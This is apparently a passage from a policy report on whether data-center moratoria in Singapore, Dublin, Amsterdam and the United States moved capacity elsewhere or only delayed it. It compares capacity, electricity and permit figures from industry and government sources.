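Press accounts of Johor's boom often count planned data centers together with working ones. BMI, for example, put Johor's capacity at over 1,800 MW in June 2024, when no more than about 400 MW was running. The table lists each stage separately. The figures up to 2025 come from DC Byte, mainly DC Byte (2025) for January and its *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) for July. The last row uses figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, quoted in BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

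| Johor, MW | Running | Under construction | Committed or at an early stage | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | – | – | – |
| February 2024 | – | – | – | over 1,500 |
| January 2025 | 397 | 206 | 3,178 | 3,782 |
| July 2025 | 487 | 324 | 4,964 | 5,775 |
| End of 2025 | over 900 | – | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | 1,110 | 602 | 2,486 | 4,198 |

The two firms may define a planned project differently, so the fall in planned capacity in the last row doesn't necessarily mean that companies canceled projects. Johor's government counted about 1,300 MW by November 2024, according to Fulcrum's *Data Centres, Energy Demand and Sustainability*. That is more than three times DC Byte's figure for running capacity two months later. The government may have included power that operators had reserved but were not yet using. EdgeProp's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity* reported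 that data centers were drawing 603 MW in June 2025, or 47 percent of the maximum demand they had declared.

Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, has grown much more slowly. In July 2025 it had 8 MW of data center capacity running, 20 MW under construction and 435 MW at earlier stages. Its first deal for a hyperscale center, the very large kind that cloud companies use, came only in 2024. Lim counted seven working data centers and 12 under development at the island's Nongsa Digital Park in late 2025, though other counts differ.

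### What the operators said

Keppel, a Singaporean company with links to the government, built a 10 MW data center in Johor in 2021. Other operators quickly followed. The Chinese company GDS, whose international business is now called DayOne, announced 54 MW in Johor and 28 MW in Batam, and Singapore's Data Centre First announced 30 MW in Batam. Chris Street of the property firm JLL cited these projects when he told iTNews Asia that operators were entering both markets "as an alternative to being able to invest directly in Singapore".

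Bruno Lopez, head of ST Telemedia's data-center business, said that the pause had stopped new projects in Singapore and that operators had turned to other Southeast Asian markets to meet demand. Dave Newitt, chief executive of the Dutch operator Yondr, explained his company's planned 200 MW site in Johor slightly differently, saying that investment was spilling over because of "inherent land constraints" in nearby markets. Land would have been scarce in Singapore even without the pause.

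GDS, Microsoft and ByteDance all had a part in Singapore's first awards and also use or plan data centers across the border in Johor. Singapore's government was short of land and power, so it welcomed some displacement, and its Economic Development Board encouraged companies to combine sites in Singapore with sites abroad. In *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023), the Board praised the winners for "linking with offshore DCs to complement Singapore's capacity".

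### How much of Johor's growth did Singapore cause?

Singapore's pause is a plausible trigger for the boom in Johor. Keppel's center came two years after the pause began, about as long as a data center normally takes to develop. Cheap land and power cannot explain when the boom began, because Johor had both before 2019. Electricity there costs 13 to 17 Singapore cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 30 in Singapore. Yet Johor had almost no data-center capacity in 2020, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the regional economic research office AMRO.

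The comparison with Klang Valley, the region around Malaysia's capital, supports the same conclusion. Data centers have operated there since the 1990s, and developers can apply for the same national tax incentives as in Johor. In 2024 Klang Valley had 107 MW in 37 centers, while Johor had 397 MW in only 12. Johor's location next to Singapore must explain much of the difference. But Johor's operators also benefit from Singapore's undersea cables and supply of technicians, so some would have wanted to be nearby even without a pause.

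Batam is also near Singapore but attracted very little data center development. One operator that bought land in both Batam and Johor during the pause told Lim that it built in Johor first because approvals came faster there. Singapore's restriction created demand for nearby sites, and how each host government handled applications helped determine where that demand went.

Most of Johor's capacity is too recent to be a direct result of the pause. Almost two-thirds of the capacity running in mid-2026 had opened since January 2025, at least two and a half years after Singapore began taking applications again. Builders in Johor can finish a center in eight to twelve months, so these were not just slow projects left over from 2021. Land clearing at one large DayOne campus began in June 2023, according to Epoch AI. The campus had 50 MW running at the end of 2024 and has since reached 473 MW.

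Singapore's quotas may still have pushed some of this later investment abroad. AMRO considers the new approval scheme workable for some smaller operators but less so for hyperscale ones, and a campus like DayOne's would use up several years of the original quota. But such a campus probably would not have fit in Singapore before the pause either, when the average approved center had a capacity of 55 MW.

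By a rough estimate, Singapore's restrictions explain less than half of the data center growth in Johor. At its old rate of 768 MW every five years, Singapore would have approved about 1,075 MW in the seven years to mid-2026. It awarded 280 MW, about 800 MW less. Even if all of that missing capacity had moved to Johor, it would make up slightly less than half of the 1,712 MW running or under construction there by then. The true share is probably smaller, since some projects went to Batam or elsewhere and some customers made do with less space. The chairman of the industry group SGTech put the investment lost during the pause itself at only 200 MW, less than half of what Singapore would have approved in three years at the old rate.

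The limit would be higher if Singapore's approvals had otherwise kept accelerating. They had grown two and a half times from one five-year period to the next, and another increase of that size would raise the loss to about 2,400 MW, more than Johor has running or under construction. But those extra centers would have needed electricity equal to about 17 percent of Singapore's 2021 use, on top of the 7 percent data centers already used, so the government would probably have restricted them in some other way.

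The leakage rate could still have been high. If 600 of the 800 lost megawatts went to Johor, for example, leakage would be 75 percent, even though those 600 megawatts would be only about a third of what Johor has built or is building.

Malaysian policy and global demand for computing can explain much of the rest. Malaysia lets new data-center companies deduct an allowance of 60 or 100 percent of their capital spending, or pay a special tax rate of 10 or 15 percent. In 2023 the national power company introduced a faster way to connect to the grid. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) traces events from 2017 to 2026 and attributes the boom to the interplay between AI developments abroad and Malaysia's responses to them.

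It is unclear how much of Johor's capacity serves AI. Lim reports that most of the committed capacity is for storage and social media, but Epoch AI estimates that the DayOne campus alone has as much computing power as 584,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips.

American and Chinese companies also had their own reasons to expand in Malaysia. Microsoft and Oracle were adding cloud regions across Southeast Asia. Chinese firms began looking there after the trade war with the United States started in 2018, a year before Singapore's pause. American limits on chip sales to China later gave them another reason to rent computing abroad. DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, which both have Chinese roots, own at least 58 percent of Johor's running capacity. ByteDance is the largest customer of the Chinese operators there.

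### Malaysia's own limits

Johor now has to supply the electricity and water that the data centers would have used in Singapore. By December 2024, companies had applied for more than 11,000 MW of power for Malaysian data centers, about 40 percent of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. In February 2026, 50 people protested at a construction site in Gelang Patah on behalf of about 1,000 residents who blamed the work for dangerous levels of dust. They also worried about the water supply, which already fails often in Johor.

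Malaysia began to restrict the industry it had attracted, as Kazakhstan did with Bitcoin miners. Johor rejected about 30 percent of the data center applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. A change to electricity tariffs in July 2025 may have raised data centers' bills by 10 to 14 percent. During their first four years, operators must also use at least 85 percent of the power they declare or pay a penalty. This rule is meant to discourage them from reserving electricity they don't need.

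Weeks after the protest, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim announced that the national government had gone further and stopped all new applications for data centers that do not serve AI. He said such restrictions had been in place for nearly two years, the news site SAYS reported in *PM Anwar*. Companies that want to move ordinary storage or video streaming out of Singapore may now be unable to open new sites in Johor either, though Chow and colleagues' interviewees expected this kind of work to leave.

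Water is the tightest limit in Johor. In November 2026 its chief minister said that the state had approved 21 million liters of treated water a day for data centers, out of 73 million requested, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). AMRO estimates that 100 MW of capacity needs about 4.2 million liters a day. At that rate, the approved water would cool only about 500 MW, less than half of what is already running. The state's 19 data centers still use only 1.05 percent of its treated water output, according to The Star's *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* (2026). Some operators are turning to other sources. AirTrunk is developing a system to recycle wastewater, and DayOne plans to treat river water.

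There is little sign so far that these limits have driven projects out of Malaysia. The investment ministry said that, as of January 2026, water shortages had not delayed any data-center investment or put any at risk of moving to another country (EdgeProp, *No postponement of data centre investments due to water supply constraints*, 2026). The ministry had a reason to be reassuring because its job is to attract investment, but vacancy rates in 2026 fit its account. Only 0.7 percent of Johor's capacity was empty, compared with 20.5 percent in Jakarta and 23.3 percent in Bangkok. Both cities had plenty of room for customers who could no longer find space in Johor, but those customers had not yet filled it.

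Fitch, a credit rating agency, expects much of the demand that Singapore turned away in its 2026 round to go to Johor too. If Johor can't take it, a possible alternative is Bintan, an Indonesian island 50 minutes from Singapore by ferry. The operator DCI Indonesia plans a campus there with a first phase of about 500 MW. Thailand has become a less certain destination. Pinsent Masons' *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies* reports that in 2026 Thai authorities temporarily halted approval and construction of numerous data centers while they wrote national standards for power and water use.

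## Did the Dublin and Amsterdam freezes send capacity abroad?

Dublin and Amsterdam are two of Europe's five main data-center hubs, along with Frankfurt, London and Paris. Amsterdam and a neighboring municipality stopped allowing new centers in 2019, and at the end of 2021 Ireland's grid operator began refusing to connect new ones around Dublin. Industry groups in both countries say these restrictions drove investment to the rest of Europe. Some investment probably left, but the evidence is mostly warnings and projects abroad that companies might have built anyway.

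Companies that already had a contract or a permit kept building, so neither freeze had much effect on computing capacity for years. Neither city had an obvious nearby site for overflow, the way Singapore had Johor, so any displacement is harder to trace.

### How Ireland closed Dublin to new data centers

In November 2021 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), Ireland's energy regulator, gave the grid operators criteria for judging connection requests from data centers. The operators had to consider whether the site was in a part of the grid short of capacity, whether the applicant could bring its own generators or storage to match its demand, and whether it could cut its consumption on request when the system was under strain. The government maintained that this "did not constitute a moratorium", according to a parliamentary answer in Oireachtas (2024).

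EirGrid, the state company that runs the national grid, treated the location test as decisive. Just before Christmas it began telling companies that it would connect no new data centers in the Dublin area until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. At the time, 65 of Ireland's 70 data centers were in or around Dublin. EirGrid had been considering just under 30 applications when the new criteria came out. In 2022 it told The Irish Times that it had closed or was closing most of them (*EirGrid halts talks with potential data centres over electricity curbs*).

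Companies with a signed connection agreement could carry on. The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development* reported that by June 2021 EirGrid had agreed to supply data centers with about 1,800 MW and had applications for another 2,000 MW. Only about 900 MW was running in Ireland then, with 255 MW under construction, according to Capacity's *Regulator puts the brakes on Ireland's 23bn data centre market*. The agreements therefore left room for the industry to double. The table shows its metered electricity use, from CSO, Ireland's statistics office.

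| | Data centers' electricity use (GWh) | Increase over the previous year (GWh) | Share of Irish consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 540 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 | 23% |

The two largest increases in electricity use came in 2022 and 2023, after the freeze had begun, and growth then slowed. If use had kept rising at the average pace of those two years, it would have been about 1,000 GWh higher in 2025 than it was, equal to a constant demand of about 115 MW.

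The freeze may explain only part of that shortfall. Construction had already peaked in 2020, according to *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), a study the consulting firm KPMG wrote for the Irish government. But the AI boom might have pushed growth above its earlier pace if companies had been free to build.

Most of Ireland's loss is still to come. KPMG counts 1,543 MW of installed capacity there in 2025 and expects existing contracts to add 300 MW by 2030, an increase of 19 percent. After that, construction would stop unless the grid operators signed new contracts. The IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025) projects that Europe's installed capacity will grow by 70 percent between 2024 and 2030. If Ireland kept pace with Europe, it would have almost 800 MW more by 2030 than KPMG expects.

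The Irish grid probably could not have supplied those 800 MW. EirGrid, the grid operator, explains in its *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) that Dublin could absorb so many data centers only because of high-voltage lines from the 1970s and 1980s, and that the spare capacity has largely run out. Even without a formal freeze, many applicants would have had to wait for new lines.

### The connection policy of December 2025

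On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced its 2021 direction with a policy that allows new connections on stricter terms. A new data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match its full demand and takes part in the wholesale electricity market. It must also cover at least 80 percent of its annual electricity use with power from additional renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland, though the CRU gives developers six years to get the projects running. Data centers with a connection below 1 megavolt-ampere (MVA), which can carry less than 1 MW, are exempt from both requirements.

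Dublin remains closed to new data centers in practice, even though KPMG says the blanket moratorium in the region has ended. When a fault occurs on a grid, nearby generators feed a surge of current into the fault, which circuit breakers have to interrupt. Around Dublin, these surges can already exceed what the breakers can handle. New data centers must bring generators to get a connection, but EirGrid says those generators would make the problem worse, so it considers the region "fully constrained" and will refuse to connect them.

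Outside Dublin, EirGrid thinks the grid around Galway, Limerick and Cork could take a total of 150 to 300 MW of new data centers, but developers should assume there will be no room for them before the mid-2030s. EirGrid's market survey found interest in building another 6 GW in Ireland, about four times what is installed. Expressions of interest are easy to make, but these don't suggest that the industry has given up on the country.

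### Where Dublin's blocked projects went

Some projects stalled. In late 2024 a finished data center belonging to the American company Digital Realty stood empty on the edge of Dublin because it had no grid connection, according to ABC News' *Ireland embraced data centers that the AI boom needs*. The local council had also rejected Google's plan to expand nearby, partly because the grid lacked capacity. Google appealed the decision.

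Other developers tried to stay in Dublin by generating their own power. AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland's Data Center Crisis Means for the EU's AI Sovereignty Plans* reports that Microsoft has 239 MW of gas generators at its Dublin campus. Seven Irish data-center sites already had gas connections, and by one researcher's count four more were waiting for connections and 22 had submitted planning requests. This option was limited because Ireland had stopped granting new gas connections to data centers by 2022. Where developers got gas, the computing stayed in Ireland and its emissions rose.

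Few projects have moved to other parts of Ireland so far. Amazon and Bord na Móna, a state-backed company, plan a data center near the village of Rhode, an hour's drive west of Dublin. But in 2025, about four years into the freeze, 99 percent of Ireland's capacity was still in the Greater Dublin Area. RTÉ explained that companies with sites in Dublin want new ones close by because distance slows the transfer of data between them, although a data center could in theory run anywhere with power, land and fast fiber.

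The claim that projects went abroad comes mainly from Digital Infrastructure Ireland (DII), a group of ten data-center companies. In 2024 it told The Irish Times that uncertainty over connections was "already driving investment to other European markets". Its consultants listed more than €7 billion of new Microsoft projects in Germany, Spain and Britain, and €1.2 billion of Google projects in Belgium and Norway. Digital Realty had also signaled investments in France and Denmark. The list did not link any of these to an abandoned Irish project. All three companies were expanding in many countries, so they might have built the same centers even if Dublin had stayed open.

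Microsoft and DII also warned the environment minister in April 2024 that a ban in Dublin would make customers "go elsewhere", according to The Journal. That September, Amazon announced €35 billion of data-center investment across Europe, none of it in Ireland, though it already had about 30 centers running or planned there. EirGrid itself warned ministers that the departure of some large data centers could start a "mass exodus", according to DCD's *EirGrid warns Irish government mass exodus of data centers possible*.

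Microsoft and DII's members stood to gain from more connections. EirGrid had less to gain, but it described departures only as a risk. DII also said its members could invest another €3 billion around Dublin if policy allowed, so they still preferred to build there. Rosi Leonard of Friends of the Earth Ireland, which campaigns against the industry's growth, argues that companies are unlikely to abandon their existing Irish sites even under stricter rules. The Irish evidence supports her argument, but it gives little indication of where companies will build their next sites.

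If projects did leave, the climate may have benefited. Paul Deane, an energy researcher at University College Cork, told The Journal that a data center anywhere else in northwest Europe would cause less climate pollution than one in Ireland, which got 44 percent of its electricity from natural gas in 2023. By his comparison, the Irish freeze would not have raised emissions even if all the blocked capacity had moved elsewhere in that region. In Spain, which attracts much of the new investment, water is the greater concern.

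### Amsterdam's pause and its generous quotas

Amsterdam's first freeze began in July 2019, when the city and Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, put new data centers on hold for a year while they wrote a policy (Gemeente Haarlemmermeer, *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters*, 2019). Together they hosted about 60 percent of the country's data centers. Officials mainly cited the shortage of land, but the region also had very little electricity available for more centers, according to Buck Consultants International and CE Delft (2020).

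The Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade group, explained in *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* that the halt did not affect pending permits or apply in nearby towns such as Almere and Diemen.

In 2020 the two municipalities replaced the freeze with quotas for growth until 2030. Amsterdam allowed 670 MVA of new connections in four districts. Haarlemmermeer allowed 750 MVA on four campuses, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area*, though law firm Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations* puts the figure at 550 MVA. Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres* reported that the quotas would have let the local industry almost triple by 2030, which implies that it had roughly 700 MVA of connections in 2019. Stijn Grove, the association's director,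 said growth would in effect be unrestrained.

Grove was right about the quotas, which allowed about 137 MVA a year, or some 110 MW of computing capacity by the conversion KPMG uses for Ireland. The Dutch Data Center Association's *Two years after the Amsterdam moratorium* (2021) reports that data-center companies added only 51 MW in the Amsterdam market in 2020 and forecasts a record 71 MW for 2021. In 2023 they added 62 MW, according to figures from the property firm CBRE in DCD's *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium*. So something other than the size of the quotas held building back, most likely the crowded grid or the limits on where companies could build.

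The 62 MW was the smallest addition in any of the five hubs that year. London added the second least, 82 MW, so Dublin must have added more than 82 MW in the second year of its own freeze.

### The later Dutch restrictions

The national government also bars new data centers of 70 MW or more, or above 10 hectares, from most of the Netherlands, with a few exceptions in the north. As in Ireland, the rule exempts existing sites and those that already had permission, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch data center market*.

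Amsterdam announced another stop in December 2023, and in June 2025 the city council withdrew the remaining room under the 670 MVA quota and adopted a "no, unless" policy (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). New centers now need individual approval, which the city will give only in special circumstances. Computable reported that when the city's executive proposed this policy in April 2025, it planned to allow no new centers or expansions through 2035. Projects that had applied before 28 December 2023, or were far along in talks, could still go ahead.

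Two weeks after the council's vote, the neighboring municipality of Zaanstad temporarily banned data centers with more than 2,000 square meters of floor space and a connection above 5 MVA (Gemeente Zaanstad, 2025). Developers turned away by Amsterdam could no longer count on building a large center in Zaanstad.

### Where Amsterdam's demand went

The Dutch Data Center Association has given two accounts of where the demand went. In 2021 it said the 2019 freeze had increased demand elsewhere in the Netherlands. Companies were then planning 211,000 square meters of new data-center floor, more than a third of it outside the Amsterdam region. In 2024, while opposing the city's newer limits, the association said the freeze had caused international demand to "drop strongly and move to other locations across Europe", especially from customers who rent large amounts of space.

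Both could be true, since large international customers can choose between countries more easily than Dutch businesses can. But the association's figures for 2020 and 2021 don't show a collapse in building after the 2019 freeze. Andrew Jay of CBRE also told DCD that the largest cloud companies were looking elsewhere, and attributed this to the whole series of Dutch restrictions. These companies account for 85 to 90 percent of new capacity in a typical quarter, so their choices matter far more than local firms' choices.

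The best-documented loss is a 200 MW data center at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, which Meta dropped in 2022 after lawmakers decided not to sell Meta state-owned land on the site. Zeewolde was outside the area of the 2019 freeze, so that freeze did not cause the cancellation. Large companies could still build in the Netherlands. Google started work in April 2024 on a €600 million center in Groningen, in the north, but DCD does not describe it as a replacement for a project near Amsterdam.

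### Growth outside the old hubs

The IEA's analysis of project announcements found new hubs emerging in Spain and Finland, while Milan and Copenhagen are already becoming more important. But most of the capacity companies had announced in Europe by late 2025 was still for the existing hubs. The think tank Ember expects a larger shift, forecasting that half of Europe's capacity could be outside the main hubs by 2035, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres will shift away from Ireland without grid planning, says think-tank*.

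Both organizations see connection times as a major cause. Ember predicts that developers will go wherever they can connect soonest, unless countries plan their grids further ahead. The IEA reports that developers wait seven to ten years on average for a connection in the five old hubs, but only about two years in some EU countries. Long waits therefore also affect Frankfurt, London and Paris, and would have pushed some projects toward Spain or Finland even without the Dublin and Amsterdam freezes.

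Spain also offers incentives. In Aragon, a region between Madrid and Barcelona where Amazon and Microsoft plan to invest, the government has declared some data centers of "general interest", which exempts developers from certain taxes and speeds up their permits. A project that goes to Aragon instead of Dublin stays under EU law, including the AI Act.

Some investment may have left Europe altogether, but Europe's shrinking share of the world's data-center capacity is weak evidence of that. The share fell from over 25 percent in 2015 to 15 percent in 2024, a period that includes years before either city's freeze, and the IEA attributes the decline to faster growth in the United States and China.

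Many of Europe's planned data centers will probably open late or not at all. Completing all of them would add about 130 percent to today's capacity, but the IEA expects growth of only 70 percent by 2030, partly because grids are crowded. A developer that can't get power in Dublin may find that developers in Frankfurt are already waiting for the same transformers, and even Aragon has had to ration water during droughts.

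## Have American moratoria moved data centers or only delayed them?

American cities and counties have adopted more than 300 bans and pauses on data-center construction, and in 2026 the governors of New York, Texas and Oregon added statewide freezes. Most of the state orders are only months old. Irish data centers' electricity use kept growing fast for two years after Dublin's freeze, so figures for running capacity can't yet show the effect of the American restrictions. The evidence so far concerns projects that are still planned or under construction.

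The evidence suggests that the restrictions have delayed a few large projects and had little effect on most others. It is harder to tell whether they have moved any, because the headline counts of disrupted projects don't record where developers went next.

### The restrictions of 2026

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. Officials mostly wanted time to write standards, and few intended a permanent ban. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists pauses of six months in Harpersville, Alabama, and 18 months in Santa Fe County, New Mexico. The moratorium in Independence County, Arkansas, runs through 2031.

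New York was the first state to impose a statewide moratorium. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until officials finish a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Axios reported that it would last up to one year (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026), but the law firm Foley points out that the order contains no fixed deadline (*New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The legislature had already passed a bill with a 20 MW threshold, but Hochul had not signed it by August.

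Texas is the largest American data-center market. In August Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals to power up new large data centers and asked ERCOT, the state's grid operator, to help audit every center seeking a connection. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data-center projects. Officials did not fully carry out the permit order. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks that followed. Some permits had cleared through an automated filing system, which the agency then shut down, suspending 17 construction approvals.

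Abbott lost reelection on 3 November. Ten days later, his office cleared the agency to resume issuing permits (Mesa 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). One of the first approvals was for a gas-fired power plant to serve a $24 billion SpaceX data center.

In September, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, halted requests to use state property for data centers (Porter, 2026, *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*). The next month she extended the freeze to air and water pollution permits for new and expanded centers. *Oregon governor orders pause on environmental permits* (News From The States, 2026) called the extension an effective moratorium.

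| | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | State environmental permits for centers of 50 MW or more | In force, probably until mid-2027 |
| Texas, grid | Approvals to power up new large centers | Unclear; ERCOT aims to publish its audit on 10 December |
| Texas, permits | Air and stormwater permits | Ended in mid-November |
| Oregon | Use of state land, air and water permits | In force until 1 July 2027 |
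| Cities and counties | Usually new construction | Varies, from six months to more than five years |

More restrictions are likely. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and in 40 of them they voted for restrictions or against development. Texas may soon freeze permits again, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January, promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes laws to protect residents.

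### Why the pauses delayed so few projects

The research firm SemiAnalysis compared local restrictions with its own list of planned data centers, project by project. In September it estimated that 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW planned in restricted areas faced delay, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). In October the estimate was 2.3 GW of 21 GW, with all the delayed capacity in three projects, according to *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (Tom's Hardware). The 2.3 GW is 11 percent of the planned capacity in restricted areas and 6 percent of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027. The October estimate leaves out the Texas permit freeze.

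A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the site, blocks a permit the project still lacks, and is still in force when the developer needs that permit. Most of the 300 moratoria don't meet all three conditions.

Many American moratoria cover places where nobody was about to build. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that four Indiana counties with moratoria had no data centers, and that SemiAnalysis knew only of early-stage plans there. Developers had planned less than 5 MW in all of Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban in April.

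Even a large state's order can leave many projects unaffected. New York exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or specified research. Developers can also proceed under the old rules if the environmental agency declared their applications complete before 14 July or if they need only local approvals. Others may be able to avoid the order by designing a center just below 50 MW, though the legislature's lower threshold could later apply to them.

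Many of the other planned data centers avoid the moratoria because of their timing. Developers can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data center, so a one-year pause may end before they need the permit. Permits no longer matter for most centers due in 2027, because about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year in the 20 largest state markets was already under construction by November.

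Capacity due in 2028 is much less certain. Barkin and colleagues forecast that the United States will add 62.2 GW that year, most of it not yet under construction, with close to 30 percent of the total in Texas. They considered a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast. Abbott's freeze lasted less than eight weeks. If Hinojosa stops permits until new laws take effect, which would generally be in September 2027, the second freeze could last more than seven months.

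### Why another count finds 75 disrupted projects

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, by contrast, counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Headlines about its second-quarter findings give a total of $68 billion.

Data Center Watch counts projects affected by any kind of opposition, so its figures can include a project in an area with no moratorium, such as one where the council refused to rezone the land. Its public total also combines blocked projects with delayed ones, and it includes a project's full value whether the developer lost three months or gave up.

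Dollar values are also a poor guide to computing capacity. SpaceX's $24 billion project includes a power plant of about 750 MW, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. The developer Cloudburst's planned 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, will cost more than $10 billion, or about $8 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX's price may include chips that Cloudburst's leaves out. Data Center Watch's $130 billion would buy about 4 GW at SpaceX's price and up to 16 GW at Cloudburst's.

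Speculative projects widen the gap further. In April ERCOT was assessing requests to connect more than 410 GW of large users, mostly data centers, although demand in Texas has never exceeded about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 GW of these requests as phantom demand. One company, Energy Abundance, announced a 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW would open in 2026, but satellite images show no sign of construction. If a county rejected a project like that, a tally based on announcements would record a loss of billions of dollars, even though the project would probably never have been built and rejecting it would therefore displace no computing.

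A similar dispute arose over construction delays. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that about 12 GW of data center capacity was due to open in the United States in 2026 and that only 5 GW of it was under construction. Several news outlets claimed from this that half of the year's data centers had been delayed or canceled. SemiAnalysis replied that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. Sightline's own database listed only nine canceled projects in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

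SemiAnalysis and Data Center Watch both charge for the project-level data behind their totals, so outsiders can't easily check them. SemiAnalysis sells its *Datacenter Industry Model* to large cloud companies, chip vendors and investors, who want accurate forecasts, but many also profit from the building boom. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a firm that does AI research and tests AI systems for weaknesses, according to Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026*. Data Center Watch has charged $2,500 for a quarterly report, and companies have more reason to buy one if local opposition looks like a serious threat.

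SemiAnalysis's audit is the better guide to how moratoria have affected computing capacity, because SemiAnalysis tried to exclude projects that were never going to be built on time. The audit is less informative about local opposition as a whole, which can stop a project through an ordinary zoning vote.

### Delays, cancellations and moves

The delay that SemiAnalysis documents most fully came from problems with air permits and a gas pipeline, not from a moratorium. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with its own gas turbines. They split the turbines between two power plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter permitting begins. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the permit applications and switched to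 fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators then opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects no power there before 2029.

By the end of this sequence, opposition and permit problems had changed the project's power source and delayed it by about two years, but had not moved it out of Doña Ana County.

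Cancellations mostly affect less advanced projects. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, nearly all cancelled projects had no equipment on order and no agreement for a grid connection. Compass withdrew a proposal in Prince William County, Virginia, and local governments in Georgia rejected several rezoning requests. Some of the developers may have tried again elsewhere, but a withdrawal alone doesn't show that.

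Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the largest cloud companies are "routing around the constraints", which could include choosing other sites but could equally mean renting space in a building that already has its permits. Amazon's warning about Oregon is even weaker evidence that moratoria move data centers. McNamara (2026) reports in *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line* that the company said the state's freeze put thousands of jobs at risk, but that doesn't show that any data center moved to another state.

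Some local governments expect displacement. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville acted after developers had approached nearby towns but not Harpersville itself. If more places respond this way when developers approach their neighbors, a developer who loses one site will have fewer alternatives nearby.

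Temporary pauses also give developers a reason to wait, because a company that already owns land and has a place in the queue for power could lose years by starting again in another state. Companies that have not yet bought land can easily avoid New York or Oregon, and their decisions would not appear in counts of canceled projects. Most of this displacement would probably stay inside the country, so a county could have a leakage rate near 100 percent without changing the national total.

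### Do American limits give China the lead?

Opponents often argue that American moratoria will hand China the lead in AI. This argument doesn't depend on any data center moving there. Frontier AI depends on computing, and a local vote in Texas or Oregon slows construction only in the United States. China has promised nothing in return for American restraint, and if its companies keep building, the American lead shrinks. The loss could also compound because AI now helps develop better AI, so a company that gets its computing a few months late may fall further behind than it would in an ordinary industry.

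The delays SemiAnalysis has found are too small to support this conclusion so far. If the United States adds 38 GW in 2027, the 2.3 GW that local moratoria are likely to delay equals about three weeks of construction. Developers can't use that capacity during the delay, but they may still finish building it. Meanwhile, they can install some of the chips planned for those sites elsewhere in the United States, while American export controls limit what China can buy.

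American construction is also accelerating. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints Towards 40GW* forecasts that annual additions will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. The IEA had already projected faster growth in China in percentage terms, so moratoria need not be the cause if the gap between the two countries narrows somewhat.

A long freeze in Texas would make the argument more persuasive. If all of the roughly 18 GW due there in 2028 slipped by a year, the United States would still add about 44 GW in 2028, more than in 2027. Before the elections, Barkin and colleagues also considered what would happen if a candidate who favored a pause won in every state where one was running. Those states had about 30 GW due in 2028, nearly half the national total. A pause would delay only the projects that needed a permit while it was in force, so the loss would be less than 30 GW, but it could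 be many times the 2.3 GW found in October.

The national halt that Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez have proposed would also prevent developers from moving projects to another state. American companies would have to wait for Congress or look for sites abroad.

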